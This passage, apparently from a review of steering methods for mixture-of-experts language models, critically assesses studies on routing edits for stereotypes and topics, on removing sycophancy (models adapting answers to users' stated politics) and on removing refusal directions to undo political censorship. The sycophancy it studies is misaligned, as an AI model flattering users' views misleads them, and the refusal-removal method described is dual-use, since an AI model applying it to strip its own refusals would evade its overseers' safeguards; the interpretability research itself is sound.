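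In one version, the researchers inverted the scores, which penalized the experts least linked to demographic prompts, and OLMoE's preference fell sharply, by 6.1 points. But this setting also disabled 58 of the layer's 64 experts and raised perplexity to 1.8 times its original value. The drop may therefore reflect damage to the model rather than less bias, because a model too damaged to tell the two sentences apart would score 50%, which on this test looks like perfect fairness.

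DeepSeekMoE is the clearest example of routing that responds to demographic words without giving any control over stereotypes. On the 300 pairs, no intervention strength the researchers tried did better than leaving the model unchanged, so their procedure selected no intervention. When they applied a common strength anyway, 68% of tokens went to a different set of experts. Yet the stereotype preference stayed within half a point of its original value at every strength up to 6.

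The 300 pairs used to choose the settings were also in the final test. This overlap normally exaggerates an effect, so finding no effect is more convincing. But the results for different strengths differed by at most nine of the 300 pairs, so the choice between them was close to arbitrary, and a larger selection set might have led to better settings.

Lee and colleagues also looked for changes in generated text in the four models that received an intervention, but no measure changed significantly in any model after correction. They scored toxicity in 10,824 continuations per model, counted negative words in completed sentences about social groups, and measured how closely the models' continuations resembled stereotypical ones. They also used prompts designed to draw out stereotypes, such as "Everyone knows that" followed by a group. OLMoE used a negative term in 10.7% of its responses to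 these prompts, both with and without the intervention.

These tests mainly cover gender and race, and none measures political slant. They also rely on word lists and automatic scoring, with no human judges. A response that praises a group for a stereotyped talent contains no negative terms and isn't toxic, so two of the measures would miss it.

The more basic weakness is how the researchers chose the experts. They scored experts by contrasting prompts that mention a group with prompts that don't, which picks out experts that respond to words such as "Muslim" or "Korean". A different expert might supply the stereotype, perhaps several words later. Fayyaz and colleagues, who did change behaviour by promoting and suppressing experts, chose them by comparing paired inputs that demonstrate opposite behaviours. The equivalent for stereotypes would contrast stereotyped and unstereotyped continuations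 about the same group. Until someone tries that, the result is evidence against control through experts that detect group words, but much weaker evidence against control through routing in general.

### Forcing tokens onto the route for religion

Athmaram and colleagues promoted experts instead of penalizing them, and worked with whole routes. Ye and colleagues had suggested that changing only the router's input could steer a model without corrupting the content that the experts process, but did not establish whether this would change the model's behaviour. Athmaram and colleagues tested this by changing the router's scores directly, so each expert still received the same hidden state, at least in the first altered layer.

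To build a route for religion in Qwen3-30B-A3B, they took 20 Chinese words on the subject and recorded which expert had the highest score for each word in each layer. The most common of these experts became the layer's target. During generation, they added a constant of 8 to the target's score in 16 of the middle layers:

$$\tilde{s}_i = s_i + 8 \ \text{ for the target expert}, \qquad \tilde{s}_i = s_i \ \text{ for all others}$$

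The router then selected its eight experts as usual. In the four-expert layer from the first section, the scores were 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and the router selected experts 1 and 2. Adding 8 to expert 4 raises its score to 7.0, so the router selects experts 4 and 1. Their weights are $e^{7}/(e^{7}+e^{2})$ and $e^{2}/(e^{7}+e^{2})$, or 0.993 and 0.007. The constant therefore brings expert 4 into the selection and also makes the layer's output come almost entirely from that expert.

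The same thing happened in the real model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its top expert normally has a weight of about 0.42, but the intervention raised the target expert's weight to about 0.96, leaving about 0.04 for the other seven experts combined. Ordinary text would not put the model in this state for 16 layers in a row.

The Chinese words provide a control. If the researchers had built the route from English words such as "prayer", a rise in the probability of "prayer" might only have meant that the experts favoured the words used to identify them. Chinese and English words share no tokens, so a rise in the probability of English religion words must come through something more general than spelling.

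The researchers tested 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". The religion route raised the probability of English religion words to 7.1 times its level under a random route. For a second list of religion words, not used to build the route, the ratio was 12.4. On the first list, the effect was positive for 54 of the 60 prompts and larger than that of any of 30 random routes.

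A random route is a weak comparison if its experts rarely run on ordinary text, so Athmaram and colleagues also tried experts that run as often as the religion experts. The religion route still gave religion words 3.7 times as much probability as these matched experts did, which is strong evidence that the choice of experts matters.

However, the size of the effect depended on the unnatural weight that the researchers gave the experts. When they forced the router to select the religion experts at a weight of 0.42 (0.55 after rescaling), religion words were 3.45 times as probable as in the untouched model. The effect disappeared at 0.125, an equal share for each of eight experts (0.27 after rescaling). An auditor who saw the router select a religion expert at low weight therefore could not conclude that the expert was pushing the text towards religion.

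In a further test, the researchers let the model select its own experts but removed one religion expert from one layer. The effect did not differ reliably from that of removing a similar expert outside the route. Forcing the route is therefore sufficient to raise the probability of religion words, but nobody has shown that any expert on it is necessary. Removing the whole route might give a different result, since the remaining religion experts could compensate for a single missing one.

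### Why digits reach the text and religion does not

The religion route raised the probability that the next token would be a religion word, but only from 0.12% to 0.83%. For money, the researchers also report a count of words in the generated text, and money words made up only about 1% of it despite their higher probability.

Changing the format worked much better. Ye and colleagues had shown that a colon takes a different route in Python code than in a clock time. Athmaram and colleagues took prompts in which the colon introduces a data type, as in `total:`, and forced the model to use the clock-time route. Digits rose from 9% to 79% of the characters it wrote, whereas a random route produced 2%.

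However, the model wrote strings of digits like "188108824081" and "040610000061" rather than clock times, in places where it would normally have written something like `float`. The researchers got a smaller effect in OLMoE after adjusting for the way that model weights its experts, and only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. Format steering changed what kind of characters the model wrote, but it made the text meaningless.

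Their explanation for the difference between formats and subjects is self-reinforcement. Once the model has written a digit, that digit becomes part of the context and makes another digit more likely. To test this, they steered only part of a 12-token output:

| Tokens steered | Share of digits in the output |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| First token only | 21% |
| First four tokens | 60% |
| Only those after the fourth | 41% |
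| All | 79% |

Steering a third of the output achieved most of the effect, so digits already in the output do seem to make further digits more likely. The researchers suggest that words about a subject don't work this way, but they ran no equivalent test on religion or money, and there is some reason to doubt the claim. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) counted words in English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again. A model trained on such text learns the same pattern, and nothing suggests that a religious word such as "church" is an exception.

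The difference could have a simpler explanation. If each token has a 0.83% chance of being a religion word, the chance of at least one in 20 tokens is $1 - 0.9917^{20}$, or about 15%. Most outputs would then contain no religion word to reinforce. With the same constant and layers, the clock-time route gave clock-time tokens a probability of 46%, so a digit would appear almost at once.

Both explanations could be partly right. An easy experiment that would help separate them is to add one sentence about religion to the prompt and check whether the religion route then keeps the model on the subject longer than a random route does. If it does, a routing change could have little effect on neutral prompts but a real effect in a conversation already on the subject. This would be an obvious concern in political conversations.

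### Nine subjects and four models

In a comparison of nine subjects, changing the route again had the strongest effect on religion, which reached about 20 times its level under a random route. Money reached 6.3 times and law 2.4 times, although law showed no effect on its second word list. Medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time showed no reliable effect. Religion's multiple was 7 in one experiment and 20 in another, so the order of the subjects is more dependable than the sizes of the effects.

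Nobody knows why religion is so easy to promote. Athmaram and colleagues expected subjects with more distinctive vocabularies to respond better, and registered a prediction in advance about which subjects these would be, but it failed. Across the nine subjects, the strength of the effect was only weakly correlated with the distinctiveness and rarity of the words (0.11 for each).

Routes for weaker subjects often promoted the wrong words. The nature route made nature words less probable and multiplied the odds of religion words by about five. The law route roughly doubled the odds of religion words, slightly more than it raised the odds of law words.

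Law is the closest of the nine to politics, so this result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to build a political route. There are candidate experts for one. *The Expert Strikes Back* describes expert 43 in layer 7 of OLMoE as responding to geopolitical names and to terms for conflicts and borders, and expert 47 in the same layer as responding to names and phrases from media, politics and news. But a route built from political words might promote religion or another subject instead, so researchers would need to measure its effect on many unrelated subjects. Even a perfect political route would only make a model more likely to talk about politics, without favouring a side, because words such as "border" and "parliament" appear in the speeches of every party.

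The religion route also varied greatly between models:

| Model | Selected experts | Subjects with their own route | Religion words, relative to a random route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6 of 6 | 7.1 times |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 3 of 6 | 3.2 times |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 6 of 6 | 1.3 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 5 of 6 | 0.2 times |

The researchers conclude that steering depends on whether a subject has its own route, but their results hardly support this. Every subject has its own route in OLMoE, yet steering barely affects the model. Only half of the subjects have their own route in Qwen1.5-MoE, where steering has more than twice the effect. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the religion route made religion words a fifth as probable as a random route did. The researchers suggest that this model's shared experts, which always run, leave no single expert with enough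 influence over a subject, but Qwen1.5-MoE has shared experts too.

Some of the variation comes from how models compute expert weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B rescales the weights of the selected experts to sum to one, and OLMoE does not. The same constant therefore raised the total weight of OLMoE's selected experts from about 0.4 to 0.98, which more than doubled the influence of the whole layer. When the researchers held the total at its normal level, the religion route gave religion words a probability of 0.30%, compared with 0.23% under a random route and 0.32% in the untouched model. A study that reported only the comparison with the random route could make this look like successful steering, even though the religion route did not raise the probability above the untouched model's.

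### A model built from single-purpose experts

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, make the best case that experts can control content. They trained small models with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert responds to one direction in the hidden state and adds one direction to it. The researchers can therefore read an expert's effect from its parameters by calculating which words its output direction makes more probable. For one expert in layer 7, those words are "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier".

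The router is geometric. It places each token and each expert as points in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts closest to the token in angle. To steer the model, the researchers move the token's point towards the chosen expert:

$$\text{new position} = \text{normalize}(\text{position} + \lambda \cdot \text{expert's position})$$

Steering towards an expert for time raised the probability of time words in 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. In one set of prompts, it rose from 17% to 49%. Blocking a single time expert lowered the probability of time words by 34%. Rewriting the output of an expert for place names lowered the probability of place names by 46% without affecting unrelated prompts.

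These effects are clean, and the rewriting experiment is particularly persuasive because it changes one known component and produces the expected result. The comparison with random experts is much less persuasive. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but the model runs at most a dozen of the 1,024 experts in a layer on any token, so a random expert would almost never have run anyway. Blocking experts for numbers and for words such as "moreover" also had almost no effect, because the router seldom selected those experts on the test prompts.

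A median increase of 321% multiplies the probability by 4.2, less than the 7.1 for religion in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the important difference is the starting probability. Words that rise from 17% to 49% would very probably appear in the text, while words that rise to 0.83% mostly would not. This is a prediction, because Ternovtsii and Bilak measured only probabilities.

The control does not seem to depend on geometric routing. The researchers also trained a model with an ordinary router and could steer it about as well. The geometry makes experts easier to find, because researchers can tell what an expert does from its position, without running test prompts. The control more likely comes from the simplicity of the experts, and perhaps from the small size of the models, which have at most 84 million parameters and were trained only on Wikipedia articles. Yet the researchers judged only 15% of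 even these simple experts to be clear specialists, and 65% to have moderately mixed functions.

The effects were also much weaker for the categories nearest to politics than for time. Steering raised the probability of financial words by 53%, military words by 20%, legal words by 19% and words about family and social groups by 3%. Ternovtsii and Bilak suggest that safety-relevant content may be spread over more experts. All these categories are sets of words, so a model steered towards its military expert might write "forces" more often without becoming more or less hawkish.

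The study is therefore limited evidence that changing routes could control political behaviour, but it shows what a favourable case looks like. Developers who wanted controllable experts could train them to be simple from the start, but would then need to test whether the approach works at the size of a useful model.

### Probabilities and text

None of the three studies showed that changing routes reliably changes the generated text. Penalizing experts linked to demographic words hardly changed even the probabilities. Promoting the religion and money routes changed the probabilities but seldom the words. Ternovtsii and Bilak got the largest absolute shifts but generated no text.

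Dense models also often show a gap between probabilities and generated text, so routing is not its only cause. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including two versions of Mixtral, on whether they refer to people by the correct pronouns in *Agree to Disagree?*. They converted each test so they could run it both by comparing the probabilities of fixed sentences and by letting the model write. The two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2% of the items. In one dataset, the correlation between the two methods was close to zero for most models and pronouns.

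A probability test forces a choice between sentences that the model might never write. Suppose a model gives a stereotypical sentence a probability of one in a trillion and its counterpart a probability of one in two trillion. The test records a clear preference, although the model is very unlikely to write either sentence. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) also reviews earlier research which found that many datasets of this kind contain large numbers of unclear or nonsensical examples. Lee and colleagues acknowledge such problems in CrowS-Pairs. In their study, a plain instruction to respond without bias raised the stereotype preference in all five models, by up to 3.4 points, while the routing change based on the experts' real scores lowered it by at most 1.3 points.

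Measuring probabilities can also miss an effect that appears in generated text. Salomone and colleagues removed a family of mathematics experts from Command A+. Judged by the probabilities of correct solutions, the damage looked fairly specific to mathematics. When the model solved problems itself, its accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on mathematics and by 11 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The samples were small, but an auditor who measured only probabilities would have thought the edit much more targeted than it was.

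Finding no bias in a model's generated text also doesn't show that the model has none internally. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) found that a user's gender, race and social class affected several models' internal estimates of the user's expertise, even where tests of the models' behaviour detected no difference between groups. Steering those internal representations changed the models' answers to questions and their hiring decisions. So editing the hidden state directly can change some value-laden behaviour. Lee and colleagues and Athmaram and colleagues did not make such edits and left the experts to process the hidden state as usual.

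## Sycophancy, expert choice and expert computation

If changing which experts run has little effect on a behaviour, the behaviour may depend on what the selected experts compute. A layer adds $\sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(h)$ to the hidden state $h$. When a user mentions a political belief, $h$ changes, and the router may select a different set of experts $S$ or give them different weights $g_i$, which is a change in expert choice. The same experts could also run at the same weights and produce different outputs $E_i(h)$ because their input is different. A log of which experts ran would not show this change in expert computation.

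Attention is another candidate, because only attention can bring the user's earlier statement of belief to the token where the answer begins. Sycophancy is convenient for separating these possibilities because researchers can add or remove the user's belief while keeping the question the same.

### Users who state their politics

A model that adapts its politics to each user has no single stance for an auditor to measure. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (*Framing the Narrative*, 2026) call this ideological mimicry. They tested for it partly by putting a short first-person biography before questions from national election surveys. The 2,700 biographies varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. In one pair, a Black man in his forties with a secondary education asks about American military aid to Israel, calling himself liberal in one version and conservative in the other.

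The user's stated ideology had by far the largest effect in every model analysed. On a five-point scale, the answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points in open-weight models, by 0.61 in Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 0.68 in GPT-6 Luna. In the open-weight models, ideology accounted for 12 to 37% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, while no other attribute accounted for more than 1.9%.

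Some of this may not be deference, since a biography followed by "Do you favor, oppose, or neither" could lead a model to answer as the user would. The researchers also cite evidence that how much a model adapts to a user's identity need not match how much it adapts to a stated opinion. Their study measured only answers, so it cannot show whether mimicry in a mixture-of-experts model involves different experts or different computation in the same ones.

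### Measuring the push of a belief

In *THESIS-MoE*, Hassani, Abbas and colleagues examined the internals of three mixture-of-experts models: OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and IBM's Granite. They measured how far a user's stated belief moves the model's answer, because a model that agrees with the user might have given the same answer anyway. They took multiple-choice questions in which the user expresses an opinion and one of two options agrees with it, then made a second version of each question without the opinion.

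Write $\ell$ for the raw score that the model gives an option just before it answers. The margin in favour of the user's option, and the belief push, are then:

$$s(x) = \ell_{\text{agree}}(x) - \ell_{\text{oppose}}(x)$$

$$\Delta = s(x^{\text{belief}}) - s(x^{\text{no belief}})$$

Suppose a user says that government should be smaller and asks the model to choose between smaller and bigger government. Without the opinion, the model scores smaller government at 1.5 and bigger government at 2.0, a margin of −0.5. With the opinion, the scores are 3.0 and 1.0, a margin of 2.0. The belief push is the change in margin, 2.5, and the probability of choosing the user's option over the other rises from 38% to 88%. A model with a margin of 2.0 with or without the opinion would also have an 88% probability of choosing the user's option, but its belief push would be zero.

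### Swapping activations

Hassani and colleagues swapped activations between the two versions of a question to find which parts of the model contribute to the push. They ran the version with the belief, but replaced one component's activation with its activation from the version without the belief. If the push shrinks, the component is necessary for at least part of it. They also ran the version without the belief and inserted the component's activation from the version with it. If a push appears, the component is sufficient for at least part of it.

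Swapping activations is a better test than masking, because a swapped activation comes from a real run on nearly the same text. The researchers kept a component only if it passed both tests more strongly than a control of the same type and the swap did no wider harm. They also required a probe to predict the belief from the component more accurately than one trained on shuffled labels.

| Model | Attention blocks | Attention heads | Expert layers | Single experts |
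|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 6 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Granite | 6 | 13 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The selected blocks were all in the upper half of each model. Some of the heads attended strongly to the words of the user's opinion and also had a large effect on the push, as expected if they carry the opinion to the answer.

Five experts are 0.5% of OLMoE's 1,024, few enough for an auditor to inspect. But the list may be too short, because requiring experts to pass both tests leaves out those that can substitute for each other.

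The paper found no single expert that passed in Qwen1.5-MoE, and attributes this to the model's shared experts, which run on every token and so "cannot appear in a routed contrast". This suggests that the search for single experts depended at least partly on which experts the router selected. One whole expert layer in Qwen1.5-MoE did pass, so part of the effect comes from that layer. The source could be the shared experts, or many routed experts with small effects. Swapping the output of the shared experts alone would distinguish these explanations.

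Work on dense models also points to attention. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small models factual questions and then told them "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" In Gemma 3 4B, probes on the feed-forward blocks, which experts replace in a mixture-of-experts model, identified sycophantic answers with up to 97.3% accuracy. Steering with those probes lowered the model's accuracy after the challenge from 42.6% to 39.6%, while steering a few attention heads raised it to 53.6%. The study tested only deference about facts, but it is another case where a behaviour can be detected accurately in a component but not controlled well by steering there.

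### Rerouting and subtraction

Hassani and colleagues then compared ways to remove the push. To change expert choice, they used the routing penalty that Lee and Choi had designed for stereotypes. To change computation, they used a belief direction $d$ for each located component, defined as the average difference between the component's activations with and without the belief. They kept the answer in the prompt the same within each pair so that $d$ would not reflect the choice of answer.

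Constant subtraction removes a fixed amount of this direction from the component's output $o$. Conditional subtraction removes an amount that depends on how much of the direction the output contains:

$$\text{constant:}\quad o \leftarrow o - c\,\|d\|\,\hat d \qquad\qquad \text{conditional:}\quad o \leftarrow o - c\,\langle o, \hat d\rangle\,\hat d$$

Here $\hat d$ is $d$ scaled to length 1, and $c$ sets the strength. Suppose an expert's output has a component of 4 along the belief direction when the user states a belief and 0.5 when the user doesn't, so $d$ has length 3.5. With $c = 1$, constant subtraction changes these values to 0.5 and −3, while conditional subtraction changes both to 0. When the user states no belief, constant subtraction moves the output seven times as far as conditional subtraction.

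The researchers also trained a gate that uses each located component's activation to set how much of the belief direction to remove. In the table below, maths scores are percentages of each unedited model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Intervention | Push removed: OLMoE | Granite | Qwen1.5-MoE | Maths score kept: OLMoE | Granite | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 39% | 41% | 23% | 68% | 85% | 83% |
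| Constant subtraction | 42% | 38% | 31% | 72% | 75% | 65% |
| Conditional subtraction | 77% | 60% | 87% | 100% | 103% | 92% |
| Learned gate | 90% | 32% | 63% | 115% | 115% | 111% |

Instructing the models to be objective increased the push by 29% in OLMoE, 24% in Granite and 8% in Qwen1.5-MoE. By contrast, Genadi and colleagues found that an instruction to stay truthful helped Llama 3.2 3B keep its correct answers about as well as steering attention heads did. Instructions may work better on factual questions than on opinions because factual questions have correct answers the model can rely on.

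The maths column shows little loss from conditional subtraction, but other tests showed larger losses. On MMLU, conditional subtraction kept 86% of the original score in OLMoE, 80% in Granite and 85% in Qwen1.5-MoE. Because guessing scores 25% on this four-choice exam, a model that fell from 50% to 40% would keep 80% of its score but lose 40% of its advantage over guessing. On TruthfulQA, the three models kept 102%, 66% and 86% respectively. Constant subtraction kept more of the MMLU score in every model, 92 to 99%, but removed less of the push. The claim that conditional editing preserves what a model knows therefore holds for maths but not for general knowledge.

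Even the maths scores should be read with caution. GSM8K normally requires a worked solution, but here the models chose between options, and the edits acted only at the answer token. The researchers do not interpret scores above 100% as better reasoning, since low starting scores and sampling variation could produce them.

A large reduction in belief push can also leave the answer unchanged. In the example about the size of government, a 77% reduction lowers the push from 2.5 to 0.575. If the edit leaves the belief-free margin at −0.5, the new margin is 0.075, and the model still chooses the user's option with a probability of 52%.

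### What the comparison says about experts

Hassani and colleagues conclude that sycophancy depends more on what components compute than on which experts run. Their best evidence comes from Qwen1.5-MoE, where the search found no single experts tied to sycophancy, but conditional subtraction removed more of the push toward it than in either of the other models.

That result is evidence against expert choice, but it gives little reason to inspect experts. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the edits could act only on attention and one expert layer. In OLMoE, they could also act on attention, so the full 77% cannot be attributed to the five located experts. An overseer who wanted to reduce sycophancy in these models would probably do better to start with attention.

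The comparison with rerouting also looks less fair than it appears in the table. Rerouting markedly raised perplexity on ordinary text in OLMoE and Granite. The subtraction methods could not have raised it, because they act only where the model chooses an answer, and ordinary text has no such point. Rerouting must therefore have acted on far more tokens, probably including those of the maths problem. Penalizing experts only at the answer token would separate the effect of rerouting itself from the effect of applying it to more tokens.

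Rerouting may reduce the push partly by damaging the model. It removed 23% of the push in Qwen1.5-MoE, even though the search had found no sycophancy experts to avoid there. A damaged model tends to score its options more similarly, which shrinks the push without making the model any more independent of the user. Penalizing random experts, as Lee and colleagues did when studying stereotypes, would show how much of the reduction comes from damage.

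### How political the questions are

The study uses 8,234 question pairs, but the share that is political is unknown. The pairs come from Anthropic's sycophancy questions, in the version that Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues released with *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). That paper describes a set that mixes questions about research on language processing with questions about politics, but doesn't give proportions. The set contained only 1,050 items, so Hassani and colleagues must have expanded it or drawn on a larger pool.

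Some items may be about neither language research nor politics. In one example from Panickssery and colleagues, a Sikh user asks whether living by the teachings of the Guru Granth Sahib is essential for spiritual fulfilment. *Understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets* (Panickssery, 2023) describes generating such items by asking chatbots for biographies and for matching opinions free from "extreme, derogatory, or contentious sentiments", a condition that would exclude much of politics. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also notes that the biographies in the repackaged set differ in style from Anthropic's originals.

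The political questions that do appear cover few issues. They come from the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz, as *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) explains, so they concern American politics. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023) counts 17 political topics combined with 58 user identities. Hassani and colleagues put each question in only one split of the data, but with so few topics, the same issues almost certainly appear in both training and test questions. The results would then show that the edits work for new users with opinions on familiar issues, not that they work on new issues.

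A single belief direction may also work less well for political questions than for others. When Panickssery plotted activations from a Llama 2 chat model, sycophantic and independent answers formed clear clusters for most sets of questions, but the political set broke up into many small clusters. If mixture-of-experts models show the same pattern, the average removal of 77% in OLMoE could combine a larger effect on questions about language research with a smaller one on politics. Reporting the political questions separately would settle this without new experiments.

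### From choosing a letter to writing an answer

All the belief-push results concern a choice between two options. A model that writes a paragraph about immigration can defer to the user in other ways, such as by leaving out an inconvenient fact or praising the user's reasoning. The edits are also untested on written answers. Such an answer has no single token where the model makes its choice, so an overseer would have to decide where to apply the edit.

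Multiple-choice tests can even give the opposite result from open-ended questions. When Panickssery and colleagues added a sycophancy direction to the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat, the average probability of the sycophantic multiple-choice option fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.62. But the sycophancy rating of the model's written answers to open-ended questions rose slightly, from 0.58 to 1.26 out of 10.

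Models' political stances also differ between multiple-choice and written answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared the two formats in their experiments on political wording and premises. In seven open-weight models, the stances measured in each format had a correlation of 0.58 and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of cases. The team tested the biographies only with multiple-choice questions, so neither study shows how strongly a user's stated politics affects a mixture-of-experts model's written answers, or whether editing experts would reduce the effect.

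### When steering changes the route

Editing an activation can also change expert choice, because the edited output enters the hidden state that routers in later layers use to select experts. Hassani and colleagues describe no step that holds those later routes fixed, so subtraction may have removed some of the push by changing which experts ran. Repeating the edit while forcing the model to use its original routes would measure how much of the removal depends on computation alone.

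Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, developed a way to steer a mixture without disturbing its routers. Before adding a steering vector $u$, they remove the part of it that the router can read:

$$h' = h + \left(u - u_{\text{visible}}\right), \qquad R\,(h' - h) = 0$$

Here $R$ is the router's table of numbers and $u_{\text{visible}}$ is the part of $u$ that affects the router's scores. Suppose the hidden state has three numbers and the router reads only the first two. Removing $u_{\text{visible}}$ changes a steering vector of (0.6, 0, 0.8) to (0, 0, 0.8), which leaves every expert's score unchanged.

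The correction protects only the layer where the researchers add the vector, because later layers mix the edited information in new ways. The researchers therefore also run the model without the edit and record its hidden states. In selected later layers of the edited run, they compare the hidden states with the recorded ones and remove the part of the difference that the router can read.

They protect routes because routing seems to depend more on the topic of a request than on the model's response to it. They added a fixed prefix to programming and translation requests that leads the model to decline them. The prefix barely changed the routes, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.03 for one kind of request and 0.01 for the other. Switching between programming and translation changed them much more. But a request with the prefix still contains all the words of the original, while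 a programming task and a Cherokee–English translation task share very few. Since routers respond to particular words, much of this difference would appear even if meaning had no effect on routing.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) report in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that the refusal signals they found by steering differ from those visible in expert routing.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on six mixture-of-experts models. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, it raised the average score from 41.0% to 58.6%, while a conventional steering method reached 42.2%. Protecting the routes doesn't explain the whole gain, because the researchers also changed how they compute the steering vector. With the simplest vector, the difference between two averages, the protected method scored 46.5%, and a more elaborate vector added the other 12 points.

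They also tried to replace single facts, using 200 examples from the CounterFact dataset. After editing, the false answer was more likely than the true one in 96.3% of cases, up from 16.8%. But the correct answer about a neighbouring fact was the more likely one in only 22.9% of cases, down from 85.0%. Conventional steering changed only 28.8% of the intended facts but preserved 68.8% of the neighbouring ones. An edit can therefore keep a model's routes close to normal and still change neighbouring facts. For example, an edit meant to correct a model's account of one disputed election could also change its answers about others.

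## Dense-model methods applied to political behaviour

Most attempts to edit the political behaviour of language models change the hidden state rather than particular experts. Researchers developed these methods on dense models, but mixture-of-experts models also have a hidden state, so the same edits work on them. An expert-level method is therefore worth using only if it removes more of the behaviour, does less damage or uses less compute.

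### Computing and removing a direction

Researchers usually find a direction by contrast. They run two sets of prompts, such as politically sensitive questions and matched harmless ones, and average the hidden states of each set at one layer. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the direction $\hat v$. To remove it from a hidden state $h$, they subtract a multiple of the state's component along it:

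$$\hat v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{sensitive}} - \bar h_{\text{control}}}{\|\bar h_{\text{sensitive}} - \bar h_{\text{control}}\|} \qquad\qquad h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 6) for sensitive questions and (1, 2) for the others. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat v$ is (0.6, 0.8). The average hidden state for sensitive questions has a component of 4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.2 along this direction. With α = 1, the edit removes that component, changing (4, 6) to (−0.32, 0.24).

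In this example, removal sets the sensitive question's component to zero, which is below the harmless questions' component of 2.2. Larger values of α lower it much further, and at α = 8 it reaches −50.4, seven times its original size in the opposite direction.

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every hidden state, $h' = h + c\,\hat v$, whereas removal subtracts an amount that depends on the hidden state.

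The choice of contrast determines what a direction represents. For sycophancy, *THESIS-MoE* compares the same question with and without the user's belief. The older contrastive activation addition method compares agreeing and disagreeing answers, always with the belief present. The first direction represents the presence of a belief and the second represents agreeing with it, so the two could have different effects even in the same model.

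### Recognizing a topic and acting on it

Frank applied these methods to Chinese political censorship in nine small open-weight models. All nine are dense, so the "routing" in Frank's title refers to a learned policy, not to expert routers. Frank infers this policy from the effects of edits and does not attribute it to any component.

Frank's probes scored perfectly even on shuffled labels, so a more meaningful test was to hold out a topic. A probe trained on five topics, such as Tibet and Xinjiang, classified questions about a sixth. Accuracy in the best layer was 94 to 100% across the eight models tested, so the models seem to represent political sensitivity in general.

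However, the test used only 48 prompts, with one sensitive question and one control each for Hong Kong and COVID. Frank also picked the best layer after seeing the results. For GLM-4-9B, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, accuracy was 95% in the best layer but averaged 79% over a band of layers fixed in advance.

Recognizing a sensitive question does not by itself lead to censorship. Probes could also detect sensitive questions in Yi-1.5-9B, another Chinese model, but it refused none of them in English and 6% in Chinese.

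### What removal did to the answers

Frank removed the political direction from four models and reports accurate answers in three of them: GLM-4-9B, Phi-4-mini and a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Before the edit, these models refused only five, three and two times respectively on 48 prompts. The edit eliminated these refusals, while removing control directions for sentiment, formality or random noise had small and inconsistent effects. In Phi-4-mini, removing one of the control directions added four refusals, more than the three eliminated by removing the political direction.

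Accuracy also improved only slightly. In a human-coded sample of 32 answers per condition, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17, partly accurate ones from 5 to 7, and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. The models already gave mostly factual answers before the edit, so the edit doesn't explain most of the factual answers they gave afterwards.

Qwen3-8B, which refused more often, did much worse. Of 96 answers after the edit, 39% described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen Square. Another 20% gave a wrong date, and only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that this model's knowledge of the events is entangled with the signal to censor them.

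The strength of the edit could also explain the invented events. Frank tried values of α from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B, all of which reverse the direction instead of just removing it. The same kind of sweep on a direction for harmful requests produced no wrong events, which supports Frank's explanation. But the same α does less damage if the hidden states have a smaller component along that direction. A run at α = 1 would help decide between the two explanations.

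The prompts used to compute the direction also matter. A direction computed from Tiananmen questions alone cut refusals on that topic from nearly 100% to zero, while one computed from eight topics lowered refusals on a broader set only from 23.6% to about 18%. The narrow direction may work better because it contains more of the topic, which would also explain why removing it makes the model lose its knowledge of what happened at Tiananmen. A follow-up check that used separate prompts to choose α can't show whether the edit reduces refusals, because the unedited model already answered all the test questions.

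Frank also tried removing a direction for gender stereotypes from one model, using eight stereotyped and eight neutral prompts to compute it. The direction was easy to compute, but removing it did not change the model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues found that rerouting failed to reduce stereotypes in mixture-of-experts models. Frank's test is very small, but it suggests that this failure may not be specific to experts.

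In a later paper, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) searched three dense models for the parts that turn recognition into refusal. In each model, one attention head in a middle layer seemed to trigger the process, and later heads strengthened it. The trigger head in Phi-4-mini measurably affected internal scores, but removing it left all 30 refusals in a test of generated text unchanged. Removing 26 heads across several layers reduced the refusals to 18. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a whole band of heads reduced refusals from 30 to 29.

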